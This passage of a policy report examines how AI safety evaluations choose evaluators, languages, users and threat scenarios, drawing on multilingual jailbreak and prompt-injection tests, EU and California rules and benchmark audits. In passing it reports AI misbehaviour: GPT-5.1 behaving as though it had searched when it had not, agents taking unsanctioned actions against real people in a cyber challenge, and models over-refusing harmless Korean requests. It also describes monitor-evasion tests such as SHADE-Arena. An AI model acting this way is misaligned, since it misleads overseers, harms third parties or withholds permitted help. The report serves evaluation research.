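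The rule on employee conversations seems likely to matter because staff may know that the company considered a test and dropped it, and an evaluator might find no document that proves it.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot appears to be much more restrictive. Mowshowitz agrees that it falls short of Altman's promise, but welcomes the choice of assessors and the fact that OpenAI did this voluntarily.

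Mowshowitz is less sure that Goodfire's role counts as independent assessment. Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, who will use its findings to improve their models, and he compares the arrangement to contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is some evidence of independence, but a possible purchase that large could matter more to an assessor than its fee.

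These arrangements give the public more information than California's new laws do, since METR, Apollo and Transluce all plan to publish. But the arrangements are voluntary, and a company that dislikes a report could decline to renew its agreement. Anthropic has set itself a deadline of 15 December 2026 to propose how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence. Public funding would make evaluators less dependent on the companies they examine, but it wouldn't by itself let them examine a training run, language or product that the company had left out of the agreement.

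<!-- Note for the editor: three things need checking. (1) The details of Appendix 3.5 (the definition of independence, the search for evaluators, the list of what developers owe them) and METR's remarks on its o3 evaluation rest partly on general knowledge, because the sources held only excerpts. (2) The enacted text of Illinois SB 315 was not among the sources. The account relies on two law firms' summaries and a summary of the enrolled bill, and the firms disagree on whether the governor signed on 6 or 7 July. Check in particular what the auditor must audit against. (3) The remit asks for Australia's proposed mandatory evaluations, but no government source on them was supplied, so the section leaves them out. The access study by Charnock et al. was supplied as background not to be named. -->

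## Languages and user populations in the test

Companies, regulators and outside evaluators can all neglect other languages by testing a model mainly in English. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026) notes that safety research also relies mainly on English. A group of government institutes has tried to find out what English-only tests miss.

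### The institutes' multilingual exercise

*Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of two open-weight models in ten languages. Singapore led the test, with institutes and offices from Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK. It grew out of a pilot that the same network of institutes ran in November 2024.

The models tested were Mistral Large and Gemma 2, both from 2024 and now several generations old. The results are listed under Model A and Model B, with no key to which is which. One model officially supports several languages and the other only English.

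The institutes started with 699 English prompts from three public datasets. Of these, 251 were jailbreaking attempts, mostly prompt injections (text that tries to override the model's earlier instructions). Another 148 concerned privacy, and there were 100 each on intellectual property, violent crime and non-violent crime. Translators and translation software turned them into more than 6,000 new prompts, which native speakers checked. A third model labelled whether each answer was acceptable and whether it was a refusal. Human annotators did the same, and their label was used when it differed from the model's.

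On average, 85.1 per cent of Model A's answers and 73.7 per cent of Model B's were acceptable. Results tended to be slightly worse in languages other than English, including well-resourced ones such as Japanese and Mandarin, but stayed within about 10 to 15 per cent of the English result.

The differences between categories were more striking. Protection against jailbreaking was the weakest, and at least one model gave acceptable answers only about half the time in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili. Protection of intellectual property was the strongest in most languages. On privacy, English did worse than other languages, trailing the best of them by about 8 per cent for Model A and 14 per cent for Model B.

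| Language | Judge and humans disagreed | What the annotators or testers reported |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 18.9% | Injections succeeded 63.7% of the time on one model, against 26.3% in English |
| Telugu | 15.0% | One model gave over 75% of its answers in English |
| Mandarin | 10.6% | Three jailbreaking techniques worked more than half the time |
| Farsi | 8.9% | In 21 cases the English answer was acceptable and the Farsi one wasn't |
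| French | 8.3% | Overall acceptability within about 1 point of English |
| Korean | 6.7% | 98 injections worked only in Korean, 29 only in English |
| Kiswahili | 5% or less | The two models differed by up to 31 points within a category |
| Malay | 5% or less | Models sometimes refused and then complied anyway |
| Cantonese | 5% or less | Models rarely answered fully in Cantonese |
| English | 5% or less | Privacy caused the most disagreement |

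The rows aren't fully comparable because some languages got only part of the test. The Cantonese set covered privacy and intellectual property but had no jailbreaking or crime prompts. Canada's annotators judged safety in Cantonese "reasonably good", but that judgment doesn't cover jailbreaking, the hardest category. The omission may also explain why the judge and the humans agreed so often in Cantonese, since jailbreaking caused the most disagreement in every non-English language where the institutes tested it.

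Over 80 per cent of the mismatches between English and another language came from differences in what the models wrote, not in how strictly annotators judged it. This is good evidence that the gaps between languages are real, at least for these two models.

The exercise had other limits, most of which Vij and colleagues acknowledge. The reported figures come from a single run per language, although earlier repeated runs in English and Japanese gave similar results. Telugu and Farsi each had one annotator. Four Korean reviewers often disagreed with each other, and sometimes with their own earlier decisions. For the jailbreaking prompts, the testers merged the system's instructions and the user's message into one text, which makes it harder for a model to identify which instruction should take priority.

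### What the judge model missed

In the most common disagreement, a model gave a warning and then provided the harmful content, and the judge accepted the answer because of the warning.

Results published by Japan's institute show how much the choice of scorer matters. On 400 Japanese prompts, human annotators found 81 of one model's answers unacceptable, and the judge caught 41 of them. The annotators found 30 of the other model's answers unacceptable, and the judge caught 11. The judge never rejected an answer that the annotators accepted. The second model's failure rate was 2.8 per cent by the judge's count and 7.5 per cent by the annotators' count, so it would have met a 5 per cent limit only if the judge had scored it.

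The real disagreement could be larger still, because the annotators could see the judge's label before they chose their own.

A judge that misses more failures in one language than in another can completely hide a difference in the model's failure rates. Suppose a model fails on 10 per cent of English prompts and 20 per cent of Japanese ones, and the judge catches every English failure but only half of the Japanese ones. The measured failure rate is then 10 per cent in both languages. Something like this seems to have happened in the exercise. According to an early account, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), the automated results looked fairly comparable across languages until human experts reviewed them and found discrepancies, especially in languages with less training data, such as Telugu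 and Farsi.

### Other ways to create or hide a language gap

Errors can enter long before scoring, starting with the translation. One English prompt in the exercise asked about "forging" handwriting, but the Malay version used *menyalin*, which means "copying" and sounds much more innocent. The Telugu translators worked from English translations of Japanese prompts, so any mistake in the English carried over to the Telugu.

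Evaluators increasingly use models to translate test prompts. In *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026), for example, Claude Opus translated the prompts into Hindi, Bengali, Tamil, Telugu and Kannada. This makes testing in many languages affordable, but if the translating model chooses a milder word, every model tested gets an easier question.

A prompt can stop being harmful even when it is translated accurately. One prompt in the institutes' exercise involved infringing the copyright of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. The Cantonese annotators assessed answers from the perspective of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, where the copyright had expired in 2016, so copying the poem was no longer infringement. Translation also can't add harms missing from the English test. When asked for secret defence information, the models refused in both English and Farsi, but the judge accepted a Farsi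 answer that refused and then recommended sharing such information through messaging apps like Telegram, which are popular among Farsi speakers.

The model also has to understand the prompt. Some French answers counted as acceptable only because the model had misread the instruction, and many Telugu answers were harmless because they had nothing to do with the question. A low failure rate that comes from misunderstanding isn't a safeguard, and could disappear once a newer model learns the language properly. If a model replies to Telugu prompts in English three times out of four, it's also unclear whether we can learn much from the test about harmful text in Telugu.

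Finally, someone averages the results. If most of the cases are in English, problems in other languages hardly affect the total, as the earlier examples of group weights showed. Reporting each language separately helps, but a language's overall score can still hide differences between topics. The overall gap between French and English was only about 1 point, but the models did 6 to 8 points better in French on one set of privacy questions and 8 to 10 points worse on prompt injection.

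### Translated prompts and local ones

A Korean attacker would normally write in Korean, about Korean places and institutions, and change whatever didn't work, rather than translate an American's prompt. In *ROK-FORTRESS*, Lee, Maurya and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the effect of the language from that of the setting. The researchers work at Scale AI, which supplies data and tests for AI models, and at South Korea's AI Safety Institute.

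The evaluation used 1,235 tasks on weapons, political violence, crime and leaks of sensitive information. Of these, 670 mention particular people, places or institutions. Each of the 670 has four versions, with an American and a Korean setting in both English and Korean. In the Korean setting, for example, the Anheung Test Site replaces Groom Lake, a secret American airbase. Korean-speaking specialists adapted the tasks by hand.

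Across 14 models, switching from English to Korean lowered the average harm score by about 10 points out of 100, and switching to a Korean setting lowered it by about 4. This surprised the researchers because many earlier studies had found that translation weakens safeguards.

To find out why, the researchers removed the jailbreaks from the prompts, leaving only short, direct requests. The average difference in compliance between the languages nearly vanished, but only because opposite differences in two groups of models now offset each other. The five closed American models complied 4.5 points less often in Korean than in English, while the five general-purpose open models complied 6 points more often.

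Whether Korean looks safer or more dangerous for the open models depends on the style of the prompt. Lee and colleagues think this is mainly because their red-teamers had refined the jailbreaks on American models, in an American setting. Translation broke some of the wording that made them effective. The low Korean scores are therefore weak evidence of safety against a Korean speaker who refines a jailbreak in Korean. To test that, evaluators would need prompts that native speakers had written and refined in Korean from the start. *ROK-FORTRESS* mostly lacks these because its Korean versions are adaptations.

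Another benchmark, CAGE, had the opposite result, with prompts adapted to Korea getting past safeguards more often than direct translations. It used AI-generated prompts on a broader range of harms. Both findings may well be right for their own test distributions.

The closed models were more cautious in Korean, but they also refused harmless requests more often than in English, in some cases about twice as often. If the test had included only dangerous prompts, this caution would have looked like an improvement.

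*ROK-FORTRESS* also shows that newer judges still have the scoring problem. The researchers compared 2,024 panels of three AI judges with human labels, using a measure that penalises both missed harms and false alarms (1 is perfect). The best panel for the original English prompts scored 0.88 on that version but 0.75 on the Korean prompts with a Korean setting. The researchers chose a panel of one Korean, one American and one Chinese model, which did reasonably well on all four versions of the prompts but was not the best on any of them.

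### Have newer models closed the gap?

The best models may be as safe in other languages as they are in English. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) gave 14 models the same 670 prompts in each of four languages. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 had perfect safety scores both in English and overall. Of the other 12, seven did worse on the four languages together than on English alone, three did slightly better and two didn't change. The average drop was 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1.

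That comparison understates the gap, because English makes up a quarter of the four-language score. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.65 in English and 0.53 overall, so its average in the other three languages must have been about 0.49, which is 0.16 below English rather than 0.12. The perfect scores could mean either that the gap has closed for the two strongest models or that these prompts have become too easy to reveal one.

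*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) found a clearer gap in a single open-weight model. On 75 harmful prompts, the model gave no unsafe answers in English but between five and eight in each of five other languages, or 35 out of 375 in total. Zero in 75 is compatible with a true English failure rate of almost 4 per cent, so the gap could be smaller than it looks. A small translation model produced the prompts and a small safety model labelled the answers, and the study can't show how many of the 35 came from bad translations or wrong labels.

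Some differences in how a model behaves across languages wouldn't appear in any safety score. According to The Decoder, Anthropic found that Claude expresses the most warmth in Hindi, followed by Arabic, while in English and Russian it more often questions assumptions and corrects details. Claude might therefore be less likely to correct a Hindi speaker's mistaken medical belief than an English speaker's, but the finding concerns style and doesn't establish this.

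### Which languages system cards report

Developers now publish some language results, but the level of detail varies widely. For Claude Mythos Preview, released to selected organisations in April 2026, Anthropic tested refusals of harmful requests in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin and Russian, and found minimal differences. Because Anthropic listed the languages, readers can see that the list omits Telugu, Kiswahili, Malay and Farsi, four of the languages in the institutes' exercise.

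Two months earlier, Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.6 had for the first time included the gap in accuracy between English and several low-resource languages (those with little training text). This is a measure of capability rather than safety. A company that already runs capability tests in such languages has less excuse for leaving them out of its safety tests, although it would still need annotators who speak them.

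Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* has one row called "Multilingual Safety". The row describes an automated evaluation "across multiple languages" without naming them, and gives only the change since the previous model. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash*, a card from August 2026, has the same row. Readers can't tell from the change alone how safe the model is in any language. The average could also improve while one language got worse, and an automated test might miss that for the reasons the institutes found.

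Large developers could easily add a safety result, or the words "not tested", to each entry in the list of supported languages that SB 53 already requires.

### Who knows who the users are

An evaluator can estimate from public statistics how many people speak Telugu, but it is much harder to find out how many of them use a particular model, how old they are, and whether they ask it about homework or chest pain. When a developer runs a model on its own servers, its logs contain much of this information. Nobody has complete records for an open-weight model that people download. Regulators mostly have to rely on surveys, complaints and whatever developers publish. The European Commission can demand more, but it has to know what to ask for.

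The choice of test users matters because safeguards can differ between kinds of users. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra applies age-appropriate limits to users under 18 more consistently than its predecessor. A test with only adult users couldn't detect the old inconsistency or the improvement.

The best-known public collection available to outsiders, WildChat, contains about a million conversations from people who got free access to ChatGPT in 2023 and 2024 and agreed to let researchers publish what they wrote. Roughly half of it is in English. But these users found the service on a website for AI developers and didn't need an account, so they probably differ a good deal from ordinary ChatGPT customers.

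### Tests built from real conversations

Developers can build tests directly from their logs. The usual method is to take real conversations, remove personal details, delete the old model's last answer and have the new model write its own. Evaluators can then compare the answers without having to guess what people ask.

Such replays can uncover problems that nobody thought to test for. In late 2025, OpenAI described using them on ChatGPT conversations and reported that GPT-5.1 had sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched for information.

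OpenAI also tested GPT-6 Astra on "challenging requests drawn from production" and attacks by human testers, and reports that Astra responded more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol. In a separate simulation of more than 54,000 internal tasks for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, Astra produced about half as many serious warnings of misaligned behaviour as Sol, according to Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*.

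Both tests draw on real use, but neither reproduces the deployment distribution. OpenAI chose the requests in the first test for their difficulty, so the results don't show how often the model fails for an average user. The second test uses internal tasks, which presumably reflect the work of OpenAI's staff, who are unusually skilled and have little reason to attack the company's systems. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that a lack of observed failures in the company's alignment tests "does not establish reliability across settings".

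Privacy limits how far anyone else can check this work. Conversations can identify people even without names, so developers can't simply publish the test. Some customers also forbid the use of their data. If hospitals and law firms forbid it more often than students, the test will contain too much homework and too little medicine and law.

Even a very large random sample may include too few conversations in a rare language to measure the model's failure rate precisely. If one conversation in a thousand is in Telugu (an invented figure), a random sample of 54,000 contains about 54 of them. If the model handled all 54 well, the evaluators could conclude only, with 95 per cent confidence, that its failure rate in Telugu is below about 5.4 per cent. They can add more Telugu conversations to the sample, but the rarest dangerous requests, such as those for help with a pathogen, may not appear in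 the logs at all.

Logs also over-represent the people whom a model already serves well. Someone who asks a question in Telugu and gets an answer in English may not come back, which would leave even less Telugu in the next test. A new product has no logs. Conversations with a chatbot don't show what people will ask once the same model can read their email and spend their money.

Another weakness of replays is that the user's later messages were replies to the old model. If the new model would have refused at the start, the conversation would never have taken that course.

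### A law that says whose data to use

New York City's Local Law 144 is unusual in addressing some of these choices. Since July 2023, it has barred employers from using certain automated hiring and promotion tools unless an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool.

Under the city's rules, the auditor of a tool that selects candidates must calculate the selection rate for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two, then divide each rate by the highest one. If a tool selects 40 per cent of men and 30 per cent of women, the women's "impact ratio" is 0.75. American employment regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but Local Law 144 sets no pass mark and doesn't require an employer to stop using a tool with low ratios.

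The rules also require the auditor to use historical data, meaning records of real candidates whom the tool has assessed. The auditor may use made-up or purchased test data only if there isn't enough historical data for a statistically significant result, and the summary must then give the reason and the source of the data. The auditor may not guess a candidate's race or sex from a name.

This prevents a vendor from choosing a convenient set of imaginary applicants, but it leaves some room for choice. Several employers can pool their data, and each can rely on the joint audit if it has contributed its own records. Suppose a large employer has 1,000 male and 1,000 female applicants, and the tool selects 40 per cent of both. A small employer has 100 of each, and the tool selects 40 men and 20 women. The small employer's own impact ratio is 0.5, but the employer can publish the pooled ratio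 of 0.95.

The auditor may also leave out any group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data. Among 5,000 applicants, that could be a group of 99 people. Small samples give unreliable ratios, but this exemption applies to the people about whom the least is known. Age and disability aren't covered.

Few employers seem to have complied. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers, where they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers didn't necessarily break the law, because the law applies only if a tool replaces or substantially assists a human decision, and each employer judges for itself whether its tool does. An outsider therefore can't tell whether an employer ignored the law or had no such tool.

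Enforcement has been weak too. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that the responsible city department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The department relied mostly on complaints and had received two in about two years, possibly because rejected candidates don't know that a tool assessed them.

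### What developers report about different groups

Developers of most general-purpose models have no comparable duty to report results by group. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) examined what developers disclose anyway. They collected 186 reports that developers published with their models and 248 later sources, 211 of them entirely from third parties. They searched these for seven subjects: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance across groups, environmental impact, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content.

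Each report got a score from 0 to 3 on each subject. A 0 means no evaluation, 1 a vague mention, 2 a concrete result with little explanation, and 3 enough detail to understand the result. Developers' own reports averaged 0.77, and third-party evaluations averaged 2.64.

Part of that difference comes from the method. Reuel and colleagues found the third-party papers by searching for each subject, so those papers discuss it in detail, while a developer's report scores 0 for every subject it omits. The scores also measure only how much a report disclosed, not how good the evaluation was. The low figure for developers is still informative. OpenAI averaged 1.18, Meta 0.75 and Anthropic 0.67 on unequal performance across groups, the subject closest to the choice of users in a test.

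Reporting on bias and environmental costs had also declined. Meta, for example, gave detailed bias results for its early Llama models but mentioned bias only vaguely for its most recent release in the study. Since companies had published such results before, a lack of suitable methods can't be the whole explanation. In one of ten interviews, someone at a for-profit developer said that bias was something "we downplay" in the current political climate. They added that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us".

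Outside researchers fill some of the gaps, especially on bias and sensitive content, but they concentrate on popular models from the United States and, to a lesser extent, China. They also can't supply facts that only the developer has. Only 8 per cent of the developers' reports mentioned the working conditions of data labellers and moderators, and third parties had published almost nothing on the subject.

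<!-- Note for the editor: (1) No page on Local Law 144 was among the sources. The account of its rules, *Null Compliance* and the State Comptroller's audit rests on general knowledge, and every figure needs checking. The same applies to WildChat and to OpenAI's late-2025 replay tests. (2) The seven languages for Claude Mythos Preview come from a secondary summary of the system card. Check them against the card itself. (3) The cards for GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Argon and Anthropic's autumn 2026 models were not checked for languages, so the subsection on system cards may not describe the latest practice. -->

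## Which threat scenarios are tested

Laws and codes name dangers in broad terms, such as "cyber offence". Before a model can be tested for one of these dangers, somebody has to decide who the attacker is, what the attacker can already do, and how much help from the model would be too much. Whether the model passes can depend on which attacker they choose.

### From a broad risk to a test

Testing for a cyber risk, like testing for fraud, requires choosing a scenario, an actor with certain skills and resources, stand-in tasks and a score threshold.

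The table applies three cyber scenarios to one hypothetical model, with invented thresholds and results. The skill levels come from the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published in December 2025. An apprentice has one to three years of professional cybersecurity experience, and an expert has at least ten.

| Step | Novice | Skilled criminal group | Agent acting unprompted |
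|---|---|---|---|
| Actor and skill | One person with no security training | Ten experienced professionals | The model itself, doing office work |
| Resources | A chatbot subscription and a few weeks | Several months, €1 million and existing infrastructure | The tools and accounts its user gave it |
| Tasks | Apprentice-level exercises on a closed network | Expert-level exercises on a closed network | Ordinary jobs in which breaking into a simulated system would be a shortcut |
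| Threshold | Solves at most 20% | Solves at most 10% | No break-ins in 300 runs |
| Result | 55% | 3% | 2 break-ins |
| Verdict | Fail | Pass | Fail |

The model could do work for the novice that would otherwise require a year or more of training. The criminal group already has people who can do that work, so the evaluator tests whether the model can do expert-level work, and it mostly can't. But this test doesn't measure speed. A group that hands its routine work to a model might attack many more targets, and an evaluator who worries about that would need to measure the time saved.

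The agent scenario tests behaviour more than ability. An agent that never attacks without permission would pass however skilled it is at hacking, and one that occasionally does would fail even if its skills are mediocre.

Safeguards can reverse the first two verdicts. Suppose a newer model solves 40 per cent of the expert-level tasks but refuses criminal requests. The novice can't get round the refusals, but the group finds a jailbreak within days, so the model passes the novice's test and fails the group's. The result also depends on the type of crime. AISI found that experts took much longer to get round one model's safeguards when seeking biological information than when making other malicious requests.

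In late 2025, the best models solved about half of AISI's apprentice-level tasks, and 2025 was also the first year AISI saw a model complete any expert-level task. By May 2026, AISI had reported that GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of its multi-step attack simulations end to end. A test built around a skilled group is therefore probably harder for the newest models to pass than it was for their predecessors.

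Something close to the agent scenario has already happened. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, AISI discovered in July 2026 that agents had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs of one cyber challenge. AISI had given the agents open internet access and disabled some safety filters, so the rate doesn't predict how often ordinary products would do the same. An evaluator who recorded only whether the agents solved the challenge would have missed these actions.

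### Who writes the scenarios under the EU Code

Appendix 1.4 of the EU's Code of Practice defines the four risks that developers must always examine:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear:** enabling attacks or accidents with such weapons or materials.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, for example because it deceives them, copies itself or resists changes to its goals.
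- **Cyber offence:** enabling large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including on critical infrastructure.
- **Harmful manipulation:** enabling the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour in large populations or high-stakes decision-makers, particularly through long conversations and where people can't easily detect it.

The definitions for weapons and hacking include both "significantly lowering the barriers to entry" and "significantly increasing the potential impact". The first roughly corresponds to a scenario with a novice and the second to one with a skilled group, so a developer that writes only a novice scenario leaves out the second part of the definition.

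Under Measure 2.2, the developer writes the scenarios and chooses an "appropriate" number and level of detail. Samwald and colleagues define a scenario only as one in which a systemic risk "might materialise", without requiring it to specify an attacker's skill, budget or time.

The Code is much more precise about the theft of a company's own model. It describes outside attackers as roughly equivalent to ten experienced professionals with several months, up to €1 million and major existing infrastructure. (The criminal group in the table is based on this description.) The drafters could have set a similar minimum for people who misuse a model. Without one, a developer that assumes a weaker attacker also has to match less elicitation in its tests, although the Code's general "state of the art" requirement still applies.

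Developers must also look for risks beyond the four. Appendix 1.1 lists five broad types of risk: those to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Its examples include mental health, discrimination, privacy, the environment, non-human welfare, concentration of power and child sexual abuse material.

The developer then decides which of these count as systemic. Under Appendix 1.2, a systemic risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities" (those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models), have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread at scale. Other features, such as speed and irreversibility, contribute to the assessment.

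A developer could use the first characteristic to exclude most everyday harms. For example, it could argue that discrimination isn't specific to advanced capabilities because small, old models discriminate too. The AI Office could answer that Appendix 1.1 names discrimination and that Appendix 1.3 lists "discriminatory bias" and the number of users among the possible sources of systemic risk. Those sources include 14 capabilities, 10 propensities (behavioural tendencies) and 13 other factors, and the Code doesn't require a separate test for each.

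The developer has to describe this selection process to the AI Office, so the Office can at least question it. If the list does include a risk outside the four, the developer may judge that risk by something other than measurable capability tiers when such tiers don't suit it.

### What California and the UK institute look for

California's SB 53 covers a narrower set of dangers, and AISI reports on a different one.

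| Danger | EU Code's four risks | SB 53 | AISI's trends report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with weapons of mass destruction | Yes | Yes, if the help is expert-level | Chemistry and biology only |
| Help for human hackers | Yes | No | Yes |
| A model escaping human control | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mass manipulation | Yes | No | Political persuasion |
| Emotional dependence | Only in the wider examples, as mental health | No | Yes |
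| Discrimination and privacy | Only in the wider examples | No | No |

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision".

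Under that wording, which AGORA reproduces, the definition excludes a devastating cyberattack if a person directs the model through it. Of the three scenarios in the example, only the unprompted agent could qualify. This is odd, because the legislators' findings mention "artificial intelligence-enabled hacking" as a concern. The law doesn't require companies to test whether their models help human hackers, though they can still do so.

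The law also excludes risks from information that is publicly accessible elsewhere in a substantially similar form, but people can have access to information without being able to use it. In an AISI study, non-experts who used advanced AI models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for a virology procedure, compared with those who had only the internet. A developer that dismissed such help because the facts were already online would miss most of the effect.

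The requirement for a single incident excludes harm that accumulates across many incidents. If criminals used a model for a thousand separate frauds of $2 million each, the total would be $2 billion, but no incident would come near the limit. Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025), a law firm's analysis, notes that SB 53 focuses on catastrophe rather than "more immediate risks such as bias, misinformation, or privacy concerns".

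AISI has tested more than 30 advanced systems in areas it considers critical to national security and public safety. It covers chemistry, biology, hacking, autonomous work, loss of control, safeguards and some effects on society. It chose social effects "closely coupled with capability progress" over more diffuse economic or environmental ones, and reports on political persuasion, emotional dependence and the use of agents in critical sectors such as finance.

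That choice also follows government policy. When the government changed "Safety" to "Security" in the institute's name in February 2025, it announced that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Companies also have some influence because the institute relies on their goodwill for access to models, as *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out.

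AISI may be shifting its priorities towards harm that happens before a model's release. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), AISI warns that risks now emerge earlier, "during AI development itself". A test scenario that begins with a customer opening a chatbot would miss these risks.

### How well public benchmarks cover the Code

In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) checked whether well-known benchmarks test for the capabilities and propensities in the Code. They reviewed public documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google to see which benchmarks the companies used. They chose five of these and added Humanity's Last Exam, a newer set of very hard academic questions. The six benchmarks contained 194,955 questions, 115,700 of them from MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects.

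The researchers had Gemini 2.5 Flash label each question with whichever of 13 capabilities and 9 propensities the question tested. On 597 questions that human experts had also labelled, Gemini agreed with the experts more than two other models did. Its agreement was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

On average, 61.6 per cent of a benchmark's relevant questions tested for hallucination (making up facts), 31.2 per cent for unreliable performance and 17.2 per cent for discriminatory bias. These add up to more than 100 per cent because a question can have several labels. The dangers that worry regulators most hardly appeared:

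| Capability | Questions out of 194,955 |
|---|---|
| Manipulating, persuading or deceiving | 642 |
| Offensive hacking | 31 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear | 17 |
| Operating autonomously | 5 |
| Evading human oversight | 0 |
| Self-replication or self-improvement | 0 |
| Automating AI research | 0 |

Two propensities, colluding with other AI systems and failing to coordinate with them, also had no questions.

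Prandi and colleagues then grouped the labels under the Code's four risks. Coverage was 88.2 per cent for harmful manipulation, 1.7 per cent for weapons, 0.8 per cent for cyber offence and 0.4 per cent for loss of control. The manipulation figure is misleading because it includes every question about hallucination or bias. Only 0.3 per cent of the questions directly tested for manipulation, persuasion or deception.

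### How far to trust those figures

The check against human experts is weak evidence of how well Gemini identified the rare categories. If only 17 questions in the whole corpus concern weapons, a sample of 597 has about a one in twenty chance of including at least one. Gemini could therefore have been bad at recognising such questions without lowering its agreement score.

Some of the labels also look wrong. Gemini labelled 1,852 of the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of academic questions, as testing a "tendency to deploy capabilities in harmful ways". This label accounts for more than half of the questions that count towards weapons risks, and without it the coverage of those risks falls from 1.7 to 0.8 per cent.

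The corpus also contains more questions than the tests companies run. Its figure for MMLU matches the total for all of MMLU's published files. These include 99,842 auxiliary training questions, while the test itself has 14,042. More than half of the corpus is therefore questions that don't count towards a model's MMLU score.

The finding that these six benchmarks largely omit the most serious risks still holds. The doubtful labels mostly make coverage look better than it is, and a written exam can't show whether an agent would copy itself to another computer.

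The choice of benchmarks is a bigger problem if readers treat the study as a survey of all available tests. Prandi and colleagues left out coding benchmarks and SecureBio's biology tests, although their review found that OpenAI and Anthropic used them. WMDP, a public benchmark from 2024, has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on knowledge relevant to biological, chemical and cyber attacks. Adding it would have raised the combined count for weapons and hacking from 48 to about 3,700. The researchers acknowledge that companies also use specialised and often confidential evaluations, but argue that these aren't part of a standard public record.

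When *Bench-2-CoP* came out, tests already existed for the three capabilities for which it found no questions. AISI's RepliBench has 20 evaluations of skills a model would need to copy itself across the internet. On 11 of them, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time, and two models exceeded 60 per cent by summer 2025. METR's RE-Bench tests AI research engineering, and SHADE-Arena tests whether an agent can carry out a hidden harmful task without a monitor noticing.

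Evaluators have since added more tests. CAISI began using ExploitBench to test hacking ability in 2026, and METR worked inside Anthropic to examine how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The shortage of results that outsiders can compare is now a bigger problem than the shortage of tests. For example, AISI doesn't name the models in its trends report and withholds the details of its high-risk tasks. The report also has no results on collusion between AI systems.

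### Catastrophes or everyday harms?

People who want tests to concentrate on catastrophes argue that society can learn from everyday harms by trial and error but might not get a second chance after an engineered pandemic. Nobody can recall a pathogen or an open-weight model that helped to make one. But if a chatbot gives women worse career advice than men, researchers can discover this after release and the developer can correct it. Discrimination and privacy laws also already apply to such harms.

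Many everyday harms also depend more on the product than on the underlying model. Testing a hiring tool for bias on real applicants, as New York City requires, is more informative than asking the model inside it general questions. A law that covers only the most advanced models seems a poor way to deal with harms that cheap models also cause. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio led, likewise narrowed its focus to "emerging risks" from cutting-edge systems, according to the law firm Trowers & Hamlins.

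Prandi and colleagues add that tests for familiar problems can crowd out tests for other problems. A company could truthfully report that it had asked a model tens of thousands of safety questions, even if almost all of them were about bias and hallucination and none tested whether the model could hack.

The best argument for including everyday harms is that they are already happening to very large numbers of people. In a representative survey of 2,028 people in the UK, AISI found that 33 per cent had used AI for emotional purposes in the previous year and 4 per cent did so daily. The UK has more than 50 million adults, so 4 per cent is about two million people. If a model seriously damaged the mental health of one in a thousand of them (an invented rate), it would harm 2,000 people. That is 40 times SB 53's threshold for injuries, but these injuries would never count as a single incident.

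Trial and error also works only if somebody notices the error. A rejected job applicant usually can't tell that a model scored them lower because of their sex. Companies may not look for the problem on their own, as an employee of one developer suggested to Reuel and colleagues.

The EU Code relies partly on developers reporting these harms after they occur. A developer that learns its model was involved in serious harm to someone's mental health, or in a breach of EU rules protecting fundamental rights, must report it within 15 days. (The limit is ten days for a death and two for serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.) These reports could reveal a chatbot that encouraged a particular user to self-harm. They are less likely to reveal a model that rates one group's job applications slightly lower across a million cases, because no single case looks like a serious incident.

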